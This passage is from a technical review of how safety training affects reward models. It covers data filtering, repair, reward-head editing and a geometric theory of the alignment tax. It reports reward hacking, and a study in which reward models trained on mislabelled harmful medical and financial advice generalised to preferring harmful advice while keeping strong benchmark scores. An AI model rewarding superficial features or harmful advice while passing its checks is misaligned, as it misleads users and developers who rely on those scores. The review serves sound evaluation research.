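The method then gives each preference pair a safety score. For each answer, it adds up the features associated with chosen answers, subtracts those associated with rejected ones, and divides by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. If the score is very low, the chosen answer looks less safe than the rejected one, and the label may be wrong. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The models got their highest Safety scores when 4 percent of the pairs were removed.

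| Backbone | Pairs removed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| | 4% at random | 92.97 | 91.06 |
| | 4% with the lowest scores | 94.20 | 90.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| | 4% at random | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| | 4% with the lowest scores | 96.46 | 90.86 |

Removing the suspect pairs raised the Safety score by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. It also beat random removal in both models at all five proportions tested, from 2 to 10 percent. The gain did not keep growing as the researchers removed more pairs, which they attribute to losing rare borderline cases that help a reward model generalise.

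The Chat score also rose, but random removal raised it more. Removing 4 percent of the safety data at random raised the larger model's Chat score by 3.6 points, or 13 items, though it should barely affect how a model judges ordinary conversation. So the Chat score can evidently move by several points for reasons unrelated to which pairs the researchers chose, and a change of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence of a gain or a loss. Some of the Safety figures are uncertain too. For the larger model with 8 percent of pairs removed, the paper gives 95.95 in one table and 94.83 in another.

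Shi and colleagues conclude that their method can change safety "without sacrificing general chat performance". This claim is narrower than saying that safety training has no tax, because all the reward models they compare learned from safety data. The comparison therefore measures the effect of cleaning that data but not the effect of using it. The conclusion also relies on RewardBench's easiest section. They report no scores for Chat Hard or Reasoning, where a loss would be easier to detect, and no separate figure for harmless XSTest prompts.

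The Chat section may also be a poor indicator of the effects of safety training. To test the method, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 5 percent of pairs with the highest safety scores. The larger model's Safety score fell by almost 20 points, to 75.14, while its Chat score rose slightly, to 90.50.

### Repairing a reward model with a mixture of data

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete set of scores from before and after safety training. The researchers started from a strong Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-4B and collected cases where it gave a harmful answer a high score. They then trained it for one pass on pairs of answers for those cases, with the safe answer marked as preferred. They mixed in two public datasets, HelpSteer2 for general helpfulness and FalseReject for harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

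| RewardBench test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | 78.7 | 94.8 |
| Dangerous requests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Offensive requests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, harmful | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Chat | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Chat Hard | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Reasoning | 98.3 | 98.2 |

According to the paper, the Safety average rose from 93.2 to 97.6. The first figure weights the five safety tests by number of items, as RewardBench does, but the second appears to weight them equally. With RewardBench's weights, the second figure would be about 96.8, so the gain is closer to 3.6 points than 4.4. Four of the five tests improved, but accuracy on the harmless XSTest prompts fell by 1.8 points.

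In the general sections, Chat Hard fell by 0.4 points, about 2 of its 456 items, and Chat and Reasoning fell by 0.1 each. The average over the three sections fell by 0.2 points, compared with 1.8 for RAMO. The repair's losses are small enough that they could easily be chance, and Liang and colleagues are right that it caused no serious forgetting on this benchmark.

Still, the benchmark is lenient for this model. The model passed 98 percent of the items in Chat and Reasoning before the repair, probably by margins wide enough to shrink considerably without changing its score. Liang and colleagues chose this model partly for its excellent performance on RewardBench 2, but they report its scores after the repair only on the original RewardBench.

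If the preferred answer in every training pair is a refusal, a reward model can reduce its loss by giving all refusals a bonus c, without learning to recognise harm. When only the preferred answer refuses and the two rewards are otherwise equal, the loss is −log σ(c). This keeps falling as c grows, so the loss sets no upper limit on the bonus.

Suppose that in a quarter of the pairs the refusal is the rejected answer. The average loss is then

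−0.75 · log σ(c) − 0.25 · log σ(−c)

This is lowest when σ(c) = 0.75, which makes c = log 3, or about 1.1. The harmless requests limit the bonus. They also push the reward model to learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests, because no fixed bonus can rank both kinds of pair correctly. FalseReject supplies pairs with harmless requests. HelpSteer2 similarly helps preserve the features that make an answer useful, because damaging them now raises the training loss.

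Liang and colleagues tested the mixture by leaving out one dataset at a time, but measured the effect on the policy trained with the repaired reward model.

| Training data | Safe answers on StrongREJECT (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 97 | 10 | 56 |
| Without HelpSteer2 | 96 | 14 | 51 |
| Without FalseReject | 99 | 19 | 54 |

The policy refused almost twice as many harmless prompts without FalseReject and lost 5 points on MMLU without HelpSteer2, as the argument above predicts. But the policy's own training also included prompts from both datasets, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came through the reward model. Showing that would have required RewardBench scores for a reward model repaired without each dataset, which the researchers didn't publish.

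### Editing the layer that produces the score

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited reward models without further training to reduce reward hacking. In reward hacking, an answer scores highly because of superficial features, such as polish or a confident tone, without being better. To measure it, they assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a correct answer and a "hacked" one that looks similar. Most pairs concern law and compliance. In one, the hacked answer cites a made-up court case to support a tenant's rights.

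A reward model's last layer, the reward head, is a vector w, and the score is its dot product with the backbone's final internal state h:

r = w · h

For each type of hacking, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled the model and averaged the difference between h for the hacked answer and h for the correct one. This gives a direction in which hacked answers tend to lie. They did this for the three or four types on which each model had done worst, and then reduced w along all of those directions at once:

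w-new = w − α · Pw

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space spanned by the hacking directions, and α is the strength of the edit. At α = 0 the reward head is unchanged. At α = 1 the score no longer depends on the hacking directions, and above 1 the reward head penalises what it used to reward along those directions.

An invented two-dimensional example shows both the benefit and the risk. The reward head is (0.6, 0.8) and the hacking direction is (1, 0).

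| Answer | h | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, correct | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First pair, hacked | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Second pair, correct | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second pair, wrong | (0, 1.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The edit corrects the first pair. In the second pair, the correct answer was more polished and the reward model relied on that polish to identify it, so the edit makes the model choose the wrong answer. A stronger edit widens the gap between the two scores. Liu and colleagues found that the hacking directions overlap with general presentation. On average, these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with a direction that separates long correct answers from short ones, where 1 would mean the same direction.

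The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 3. As strength increased, accuracy on their own benchmark generally rose at first, but large values could eventually lower it, or lower accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. They found no single strength that suited every model, so they chose one for each, between 1.10 and 2.50. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was already slightly below its original RM-Bench accuracy at 1.10.

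The next table shows accuracy before and after the edit. The Chat Hard column covers 419 pairs that Liu and colleagues took from the RewardBench section of that name. They report results for two groups, which the table combines into an average weighted by number of items.

| Reward model | α | Hacking types edited | Chat Hard pairs | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 63.0 → 72.1 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
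| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 64.7 → 66.6 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.7 → 84.2 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 82.6 → 83.1 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 58.5 → 69.2 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 63.7 → 69.0 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 88.5 → 85.9 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
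| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 76.6 → 72.8 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The edit greatly improved accuracy on the types of hacking it targeted, measured on test pairs that the researchers had not used to find the directions. Some directions came from as few as three pairs, which makes the improvement more impressive.

Its effect on the Chat Hard pairs depended on the model's starting accuracy. The four models that began below 65 percent all improved. Of the four that began higher, one gained half a point and three lost between 0.5 and 3.8 points, including Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which RAMO started. A model that often makes mistakes because of superficial features probably gains more from relying on them less, while a better model may have been using the same features sensibly. This explanation is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish a pattern. The paper states that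 accuracy on the types of hacking it did not target improved in all eight models, but its results show a fall in three.

RM-Bench accuracy rose in seven of the eight models, but there are two reasons to doubt that this shows a negative tax. Liu and colleagues consulted RM-Bench when they chose each model's edit strength, so they had already avoided strengths that did much harm there. They also used only its hard set, where several unedited models scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. RM-Mistral, for example, got 16.5 percent of the chat items right. A model that scores so far below chance must be systematically rewarding some misleading feature, which is the fault the edit is meant to correct. The gains therefore show that the correction carries over to other subjects, but they are weak evidence about how the edit affects ordinary judgement.

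The average also hides losses in particular subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent on chat but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent on mathematics. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B lost 7 points on code.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to stop a reward model from learning such shortcuts during training, instead of removing them afterwards. Their reward is

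r = θ · Φ

where θ describes how strongly each of a set of factors is present in an answer, and Φ gives each factor's weight. Neither can be negative. Training treats both as uncertain quantities and pulls them towards a prior distribution that favours values near zero, so a factor needs good support in the data to keep a large weight. If the two factors were correctness and length, and training had reduced the weight on length to zero, a correct answer would earn the same reward at any length. No factor can lower a score in this design, whereas an edit with α above 1 turns a reward into a penalty. The paper reports less over-optimisation and greater robustness to unfamiliar data. It addresses reward hacking in general, so it offers no comparison of a reward model before and after safety training.

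### Whether general data prevents the loss

The results for RAMO and the repaired Qwen3-4B model fit the idea that mixing in general data protects a reward model. Both started as strong Skywork models, and both gained most on DoNotAnswer. RAMO's labels all came from its pool of rules, and it lost 1.8 points on average outside the Safety section. The Qwen3-4B model also trained on HelpSteer2 and FalseReject, and lost only 0.2. Its accuracy on harmless XSTest prompts fell by 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for RAMO. Malik and colleagues also found a benefit from mixing, since adding a second collection of pairs restored most of a reward model's ability to spot factual errors. However, RAMO and the Qwen3-4B model also differ in their backbone, learning rate and safety data, so the mixture may not explain the smaller loss.

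Liu and colleagues provide a little more evidence by comparing their edit with ordinary fine-tuning on 157 hacking pairs mixed with general ones. RM-Mistral's accuracy on the types of hacking that the edit did not target fell from 72.3 to 71.3 percent when the mixture had three general pairs for every hacking pair, but rose to 78.6 percent when it had five. The gain on the targeted types was equally large with both mixtures. The other seven models showed much smaller differences between the mixtures, and the researchers did not try fine-tuning without general data.

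The table gives the change in percentage points for each study. The safety figure for the Qwen3-4B model uses RewardBench's weights, and a dash means the study reports no comparable score.

| Reward model | Safety | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | +2.4 | −4.4 | +1.1 | −2.0 | General scores for the same pairs with other labels |
| SAFER, 4% of pairs removed (1B / 3B) | +1.9 / +1.6 | +1.4 / +1.8 | – | – | Any model trained on general pairs; harmless prompts separately |
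| ARES, repaired Qwen3-4B | +3.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | The reward model repaired without general data; RewardBench 2 |
| HARVE, eight models | – | – | −3.8 to +10.7 (419 pairs) | – | The other RewardBench sections; policies trained with the edited models |

Three copies of one reward model would be enough to separate the effects. The first would train on safety pairs alone, the second on the same safety pairs plus general ones, and the third on the general pairs alone. The difference between the first two would measure how much mixing protects, and the difference between the last two would measure the remaining safety tax. Each copy would need several training runs because Chat scores vary so much, but the data and compute required would be modest. RAMO needed only 1,000 pairs, and repairing the Qwen3-4B model took two and a half hours on eight processors.

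## A reward model that came to prefer harmful advice and kept a high score

Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that a benchmark can largely miss a change in a reward model's judgement. They trained two good reward models to prefer harmful advice in one field. The models then preferred it in seven other fields too, but their overall scores on RewardBench 2 fell by only 3 to 5 points.

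### Reversed labels in one field

The models were Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, both openly available and from the same developer. The Llama-based one tops Malik and colleagues' list of the best models on RewardBench 2. Puri and Prakash trained copies of each on 1,000 preference pairs, either all medical or all financial. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful advice marked as better.

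In one financial pair, a 27-year-old has $11,000 of credit card debt at 22 percent interest and a new employer that matches retirement contributions. The harmful answer recommends putting off the retirement plan because the card supposedly costs more in a month than the match is worth in a year. The interest is actually about $200 a month, and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year. The two answers sound equally competent, so a reward model has to score them on their substance.

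Another copy of each model served as a control. Its training differed only in the 1,000 medical pairs, which each contain two sound answers, with the politer one marked as better. The control therefore shows what this kind of training does without harmful labels.

The researchers then tested every version on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

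| Reward model | Original | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 0.0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen-based | 0.0 | 7.3 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

(The paper also gives 95.5 percent for the Llama-based model with financial training, but its results for the eight fields average 97.6.)

After medical training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 97 percent of legal pairs and 83 percent of financial pairs, but only 55 percent of relationship pairs. Researchers had already seen the effects of narrow training spread like this in language models, and they call it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict it. The paper attributes it to general misbehaviour being a more stable and efficient solution for the model than misbehaviour confined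 to the training task.

The reward model had mostly learned to prefer bad advice rather than harmful answers of every kind. Puri and Prakash also wrote 800 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17 percent of these pairs after medical training and 37 percent after financial training, up from 0.5 percent.

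### The scores on RewardBench 2

The next table shows the Llama-based model's RewardBench 2 scores, with the change from the original in brackets.

| Subset | Original | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.4 | 76.7 (−7.7) | 77.8 (−6.6) |
| Focus | 98.4 | 97.2 (−1.2) | 97.6 (−0.8) |
| Math | 78.1 | 75.4 (−2.7) | 72.1 (−6.0) |
| Precise Instruction Following | 65.3 | 53.4 (−11.9) | 55.6 (−9.7) |
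| Safety | 96.3 | 85.3 (−11.0) | 89.8 (−6.6) |
| Ties | 80.5 | 83.1 (+2.6) | 81.3 (+0.8) |
| Overall | 83.8 | 78.5 (−5.3) | 79.0 (−4.8) |

Both altered models still scored higher overall than the untouched Qwen-based model, which got 77.9. Either would have come sixth in the list that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. (They measured 78.4 for the untouched Qwen-based model, so the lead after medical training is very thin.)

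The subset scores don't clearly reveal the preference for harmful advice either. After financial training, the model preferred harmful advice in nearly every pair, yet its Safety score of 89.8 was higher than those of four models in the 2025 list. After medical training, its Safety score was 85.3, which is lower than any in the list and might have worried a careful reader. But instruction following fell slightly more than Safety, though the difference amounts to fewer than two of the 160 instruction-following items. The signal was clearer in the Qwen-based model, whose Safety score fell by about 12 points with either kind of training, while no other subset fell by much more than 5.

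The overall score moved so little partly because Safety is one of six equally weighted subsets. An 11-point drop there lowers the total by only 1.8 points. If the original Llama-based model had failed every Safety item and kept its other scores, it would still have scored about 68.

A more important reason is that a reward model can pass the Safety items by preferring refusals, such as refusing to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, even if it can't tell good medical advice from bad. In Puri and Prakash's pairs, both answers give advice and only one is sound. The closest match in RewardBench 2 is probably Factuality, which includes answers with subtle errors, and the score on it fell by 7 or 8 points.

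### Smaller margins, even without harmful labels

RewardBench 2 also misses changes in the size of a reward model's preferences. For most items it records only which answer ranks first, so a correct answer that wins by 37 points counts the same as one that wins by 3. (Ties does compare margins, but only with one another, so it doesn't register an equal shrinking of all of them.)

On the advice pairs, the original Llama-based model scored the sound answer an average of 37 points higher than the harmful one. After training on harmful labels, it scored the harmful answer an average of about 3 points higher.

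Puri and Prakash traced both changes to the backbone's final internal state h. Its dot product with the reward head w gives the score, which can also be written as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and α is the angle between them. Training barely changed either length or the direction of w, so nearly all of the change in the scores came from the direction of h.

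Two answers whose states point in almost the same direction must get almost the same score. If both states have length ‖h‖ and the angle between them is θ, the largest possible margin between their scores is 2 · ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · sin(θ/2). In the original model, θ averaged 27.6 degrees, so the margin could be at most about 69. Medical training reduced θ to 3.5 degrees, which lowered that limit to about 9.

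The average scores below follow from the lengths and angles in the paper. A positive margin favours the sound answer.

| Llama-based model | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Score, sound | Score, harmful | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6° | 30.1 | −7.0 | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Medical training | 3.5° | 0.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| Financial training | 4.0° | −0.8 | 2.8 | −3.6 |

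The row for the politeness control is the most informative. That model's training data contained no harmful answers, and it still scored the sound answer higher in about 90 percent of pairs, but its angle and margin fell almost as far as those of the harmful versions. Medical training on harmful labels moved the average margin by about 40 points, and politeness training alone moved it by 34. Without the control, a reader would have attributed the whole change to the harmful content.

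The harmful labels made the remaining difference later in training, by changing which kind of answer was closer in angle to the reward head, though only by about a degree. After 10 of 63 steps, the gap in angle between the two kinds of answer had already shrunk by about 70 percent, but the Llama-based model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8 percent of pairs with medical training and 3 percent with financial training.

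Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow training compresses a reward model's scores whatever the training data contains. The evidence is good, but it comes from data whose labels mostly contradicted the model's existing rankings. The original model ranked only 40 percent of the politeness pairs the way the labels did, and presumably ranked nearly all of the harmful pairs the opposite way. When a model ranks pairs against the labels by a wide margin, the quickest way to reduce the training loss is to shrink the margin. A margin of 37 in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 37, and a margin of zero gives 0.69. Safety labels often match the rankings a reward model already produces, and in that case the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The training also included a term that keeps scores centred near zero, which might have contributed to the compression. Someone would have to measure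 whether ordinary safety training shrinks margins.

### Does a smaller margin matter?

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a loss, since dividing every score by 12 would reduce a margin of 37 to about 3 without changing any ranking. Best-of-n sampling would select the same answers, and GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group, would give the same training signal. But in PPO with a fixed KL penalty coefficient β, the penalty would count for 12 times as much relative to the reward, and the policy would learn less from the reward unless the developer lowered β.

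Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation removes the effect of scale. For the Llama-based model, this ratio is 2.8 in the original and 1.3 in the politeness control. Politeness training therefore removed about half of the model's ability to separate sound advice from harmful advice, rather than only rescaling its scores. If the margins were normally distributed, a ratio of 1.3 would give roughly 10 percent of pairs a negative margin, close to the 9.5 percent observed.

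Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time scales as the average variance of those scores to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. They normalise the scores before comparing reward models, so that differences in scale don't matter. The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't measure it.

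However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites theoretical work suggesting that ranking answers correctly may matter more for training a policy than assigning precise reward values. Smaller margins could even be an improvement if the original model was overconfident. When a well-calibrated reward model gives one answer an 80 percent chance of being better, that answer is better 80 percent of the time. A margin of 37 amounts to near certainty, which is hard to justify for a model that fails 16 percent of a benchmark. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' calibration on RewardBench 2 correlates strongly but not perfectly with accuracy, so calibration is worth reporting separately.

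Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy with the altered reward models, so nobody has yet shown what effect they would have on one. That would depend partly on which answers the policy writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward has little effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce the answer that earns it. A policy that almost never gives dangerous medical advice might therefore be slow to learn it from a bad reward model. But the advice in these pairs is plausible and fluent, and an ordinary policy probably writes something like it now and then. Shang and colleagues also designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to more damaging errors. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

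Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same harmful pairs. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67 to 71 percent of test pairs, up from 25 percent. Yet when the model wrote 800 answers to open-ended questions, an automatic judge found none of them misaligned. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models to this kind of training. That may be right, but a language model's probabilities depend heavily on wording as well as on the quality of the advice, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those of the reward models.

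### Reading a stable score after safety training

In safety training, by contrast, a developer wants the reward model's judgement of harm to change and everything else to stay the same. If a model can reverse its judgement of advice in eight fields and lose only 5 points overall, it can presumably lose a smaller ability and keep its overall score. A stable total after safety training is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost. For example, the repaired Qwen3-4B model may have become worse at judging medical or legal advice without any change in its reported scores, because RewardBench has no section for either.

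The benchmark is still useful to a developer who has the scores from before and after training. A 5-point drop is well above the roughly 1-point difference that Malik and colleagues found between similar training runs, so it would be a good reason to investigate. But someone who downloads the altered model sees a strong score and has no earlier one to compare it with. Researchers often use reward models that others have trained. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), for instance, used the original version of this same Llama-based model to relabel its test set.

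Developers could learn more by testing reward models in fields that the safety data doesn't cover, using pairs in which both answers try to help but only one is sound. Plain ranking accuracy was enough to reveal the problem on Puri and Prakash's pairs, where it fell from 100 percent to 12 percent after medical training and to 2 percent after financial training. Large margins don't make up for a lack of this coverage. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* found that reward models trained on two common datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had reasonably large margins but did worse on its test than one trained on a third dataset, SHP. The comparisons in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF were less closely connected to those in the test.

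Margins are still worth reporting alongside accuracy, preferably divided by their standard deviation. *WildReward* (2026) offers another useful format, a plot of accuracy on only the pairs whose margin exceeds a rising threshold. A well-calibrated model should become more accurate as the threshold rises.

The most valuable addition would be the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a benign control like the one Puri and Prakash trained. They published no such figure for theirs, so we can't tell how much of the 5-point loss came from the harmful labels and how much any narrow training would have caused. They also trained most versions only once, and used two reward models from one developer and pairs written entirely by language models.

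Their control wasn't perfectly neutral either. The politer answers were 29 percent longer than the others, hedged more and tended to be less specific. The researchers think this may explain why the control sometimes preferred harmful advice, which also tends to be reassuring. In the medical pairs, the Llama-based control did so 22 percent of the time, and 40 percent when the researchers updated all the model's weights instead of a small added set. A developer who rewards a warmer bedside manner could also end up with a reward model that sometimes prefers harmful advice, even without any harmful training data.

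## Whether spare room in the backbone lowers the cost

A larger backbone might lose less general capability during safety training because it may have capacity to spare. The evidence from policies is mixed. Bai and colleagues found losses in small models and gains in large ones, but OpenAI's largest model lost the most, and Zahraei and colleagues found no significant correlation between parameter count and their version of the safety tax. Size might help because of representational redundancy, which means spare or duplicated capacity in a model's internal activations, but spare capacity and duplicated capacity lead to different predictions.

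### Unused directions and duplicated abilities

A reward model's score is r = w · h, where w is the reward head and h is the backbone's internal state, a list of d numbers (d is the model's width). Suppose the first number in h tracks whether an answer is correct, and the second is unused. Safety training can make the second number track how dangerous the content looks, and change the reward head's weights on these two numbers from (1, 0) to (1, −1), without changing the first number.

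| Pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry homework | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |

The algebra margin stays the same. In the chemistry pair, the correct answer has to mention a toxic gas, so the reward model now scores the wrong one higher, even though its internal state still encodes which answer is correct. Spare directions can protect what the backbone has learned, but they don't guarantee that the reward model will rank answers as it did before, because it combines everything into one score.

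Now suppose that both numbers track correctness. A correct answer has the state (1, 1), a wrong one has (0, 0), and the reward head is (1, 1), so the margin is 2. If safety training overwrites the second number with something irrelevant, the margin falls to 1, but the correct answer still ranks higher. Accuracy drops only when training damages the other copy as well. Duplication may partly explain why averaging weights works, if *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* is right that the averaged model can draw on two versions of the same feature.

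If a larger backbone mainly has more unused directions, safety training should leave its margins on most ordinary pairs almost unchanged. If it mainly has more copies of each ability, margins should shrink while accuracy holds, and accuracy should then fall quite suddenly as training removes the last copies. A benchmark that records only rankings can't distinguish these two cases until accuracy falls. More of one kind of redundancy also means less of the other, since every extra copy occupies a direction that could have been used for safety.

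### A theory of unused directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) works out the mathematics of unused directions. Young assumes that a model represents concepts and abilities as directions in the space of its activations at a given layer, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Safety has one direction, v. Each capability has a direction cᵢ, along which a small change to the activations would raise that capability fastest. All these vectors have length 1.

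Alignment training shifts the activations by δ. The length of δ can't exceed a budget B, which stands in for the KL penalty. For small shifts,

safety gain = v · δ

change in capability i = cᵢ · δ

Young then defines the tax rate as

τ = ‖Pv‖²

where P projects onto the subspace that the capability directions span. The rate is 0 if safety is perpendicular to every capability and 1 if it lies entirely within their subspace. A developer who insists that no capability may change can still gain up to

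B√(1 − τ)

in safety, compared with B if capabilities may change freely.

The first two-parameter example of gradient projection has the same geometry, with τ = 0.36. If its projected step were as long as the ordinary one, it would achieve √(1 − 0.36) = 80 percent of the ordinary safety gain.

Width matters because models represent more features than they have dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/d. With m′ capabilities that have nothing to do with safety, the tax rate is roughly

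τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The first term comes from capabilities that really are related to safety, and it doesn't shrink as models get wider. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may depend on the same skills as manipulation, such as anticipating a reader's objections.

The table uses an invented value of 0.04 for τ₀. A width of 4,096 is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Width d | Unrelated capabilities m′ | m′/d | τ | Safety available at no capability cost |
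|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.195 | 0.24 | 87% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.049 | 0.09 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.195 | 0.24 | 87% |

With 200 capabilities to protect, making the model four times as wide raises the safety available from 87 to 95 percent of the maximum. But developers build larger models so that the models can do more. If the number of capabilities also grows fourfold, as in the last row, m′/d stays the same and the extra width doesn't raise the safety available. If the number only doubles, to 400, the safety available is 93 percent of the maximum. Young proves that, in general, scaling helps only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than width.

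The prediction depends heavily on how many capabilities a developer counts, and it isn't obvious how to count them. A developer who cares about seven benchmarks would gain almost nothing from the wider model (97.9 percent compared with 97.6), while one who wants to protect several thousand separate skills might find no free directions in either model. Niu and colleagues' projection method made models less safe when it protected more general examples, which is some evidence that the room is limited in practice.

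The m′/d term also depends on a strong assumption. Young's main theorem requires the capability directions to be nearly perpendicular, which limits their number to roughly 64 at a width of 4,096. For 200 capabilities, the estimate uses a separate result that assumes random directions. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations, so the true rate of improvement could be quite different.

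### A tax rate without a sign

Because τ is a square, it can't show whether safety and a capability help or hinder each other. Young's trade-off curve for a single capability does show this. If α is the angle between v and c, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given change in capability ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The next table follows from this equation, with B = 1.

| Angle α | τ | Change in capability when safety is highest | Safety available with capability fixed |
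|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

When the angle α is zero, Young's equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, which is the best case for a developer. They conflict only at obtuse angles, and most at 180 degrees. Yet Young calls the trade-off at zero "linear and unavoidable" and treats angles near zero as the hardest kind of alignment problem. That would make sense if v pointed towards harm and training moved the model the other way, but the paper defines v · δ as a gain in safety.

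The paper does include a result on negative taxes, in which improving a capability also makes the model safer. But its main tax rate, τ, is the same at 60 and 120 degrees, even though safety training alone would improve the capability at 60 degrees and damage it at 120. So τ measures how much safety a developer gives up by holding capabilities exactly fixed, which a developer would have no reason to do at 60 degrees, rather than how much performance the model loses.

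The missing sign also changes what the scaling law predicts. An unrelated capability is as likely to point slightly towards safety as slightly away from it. Ordinary safety training would therefore improve about half of the 200 unrelated capabilities and weaken the other half, so the average change would be near zero at any width. Greater width would make the individual changes smaller, since their typical size is B/√d, or about 3 percent of B at a width of 1,024 and 1.6 percent at 4,096. On this theory, the changes should vary less across benchmarks in a wider model, but the average loss would not necessarily be smaller.

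An average drop in capability would have to come from capabilities that conflict with safety, or from curvature, which the theory leaves out. Curvature could matter a lot, because pretraining has already moved the model towards a low point of its training loss, where steps in most directions raise that loss somewhat.

Young does keep track of signs when a developer has two safety goals at once. Suppose the directions for harmlessness and helpfulness have a cosine of ρ = −0.2, a mild conflict. Reasoning has a cosine of a = −0.5 with harmlessness and b = 0.5 with helpfulness. Holding reasoning fixed changes the cosine between the two goals to

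(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.07

The conflict disappears because it arose entirely through reasoning. This idea is useful for reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, where Bai and colleagues found a clear conflict between the two goals. Protecting an ability could sometimes make them easier to combine.

Young reports no experiment. He shows that his geometry fits earlier results on null-space projection, LoRA and weight averaging, but says these fits aren't evidence, since many models of the trade-off would fit equally well. The fit with averaging has another problem. A linear theory puts the averaged model exactly on the straight line between the old model and the new one, so it can't explain the result if averaging beats that line in practice.

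The proposed test measures each task's overlap with safety in models of increasing width. An overlap that keeps shrinking would be accidental, while one that levels off would reflect a real connection between the task and safety. The theory is useful in practice mainly because researchers could run this test before any safety training. They should record the signed cosine v · cᵢ rather than its square, because the sign predicts whether the task will gain or lose.

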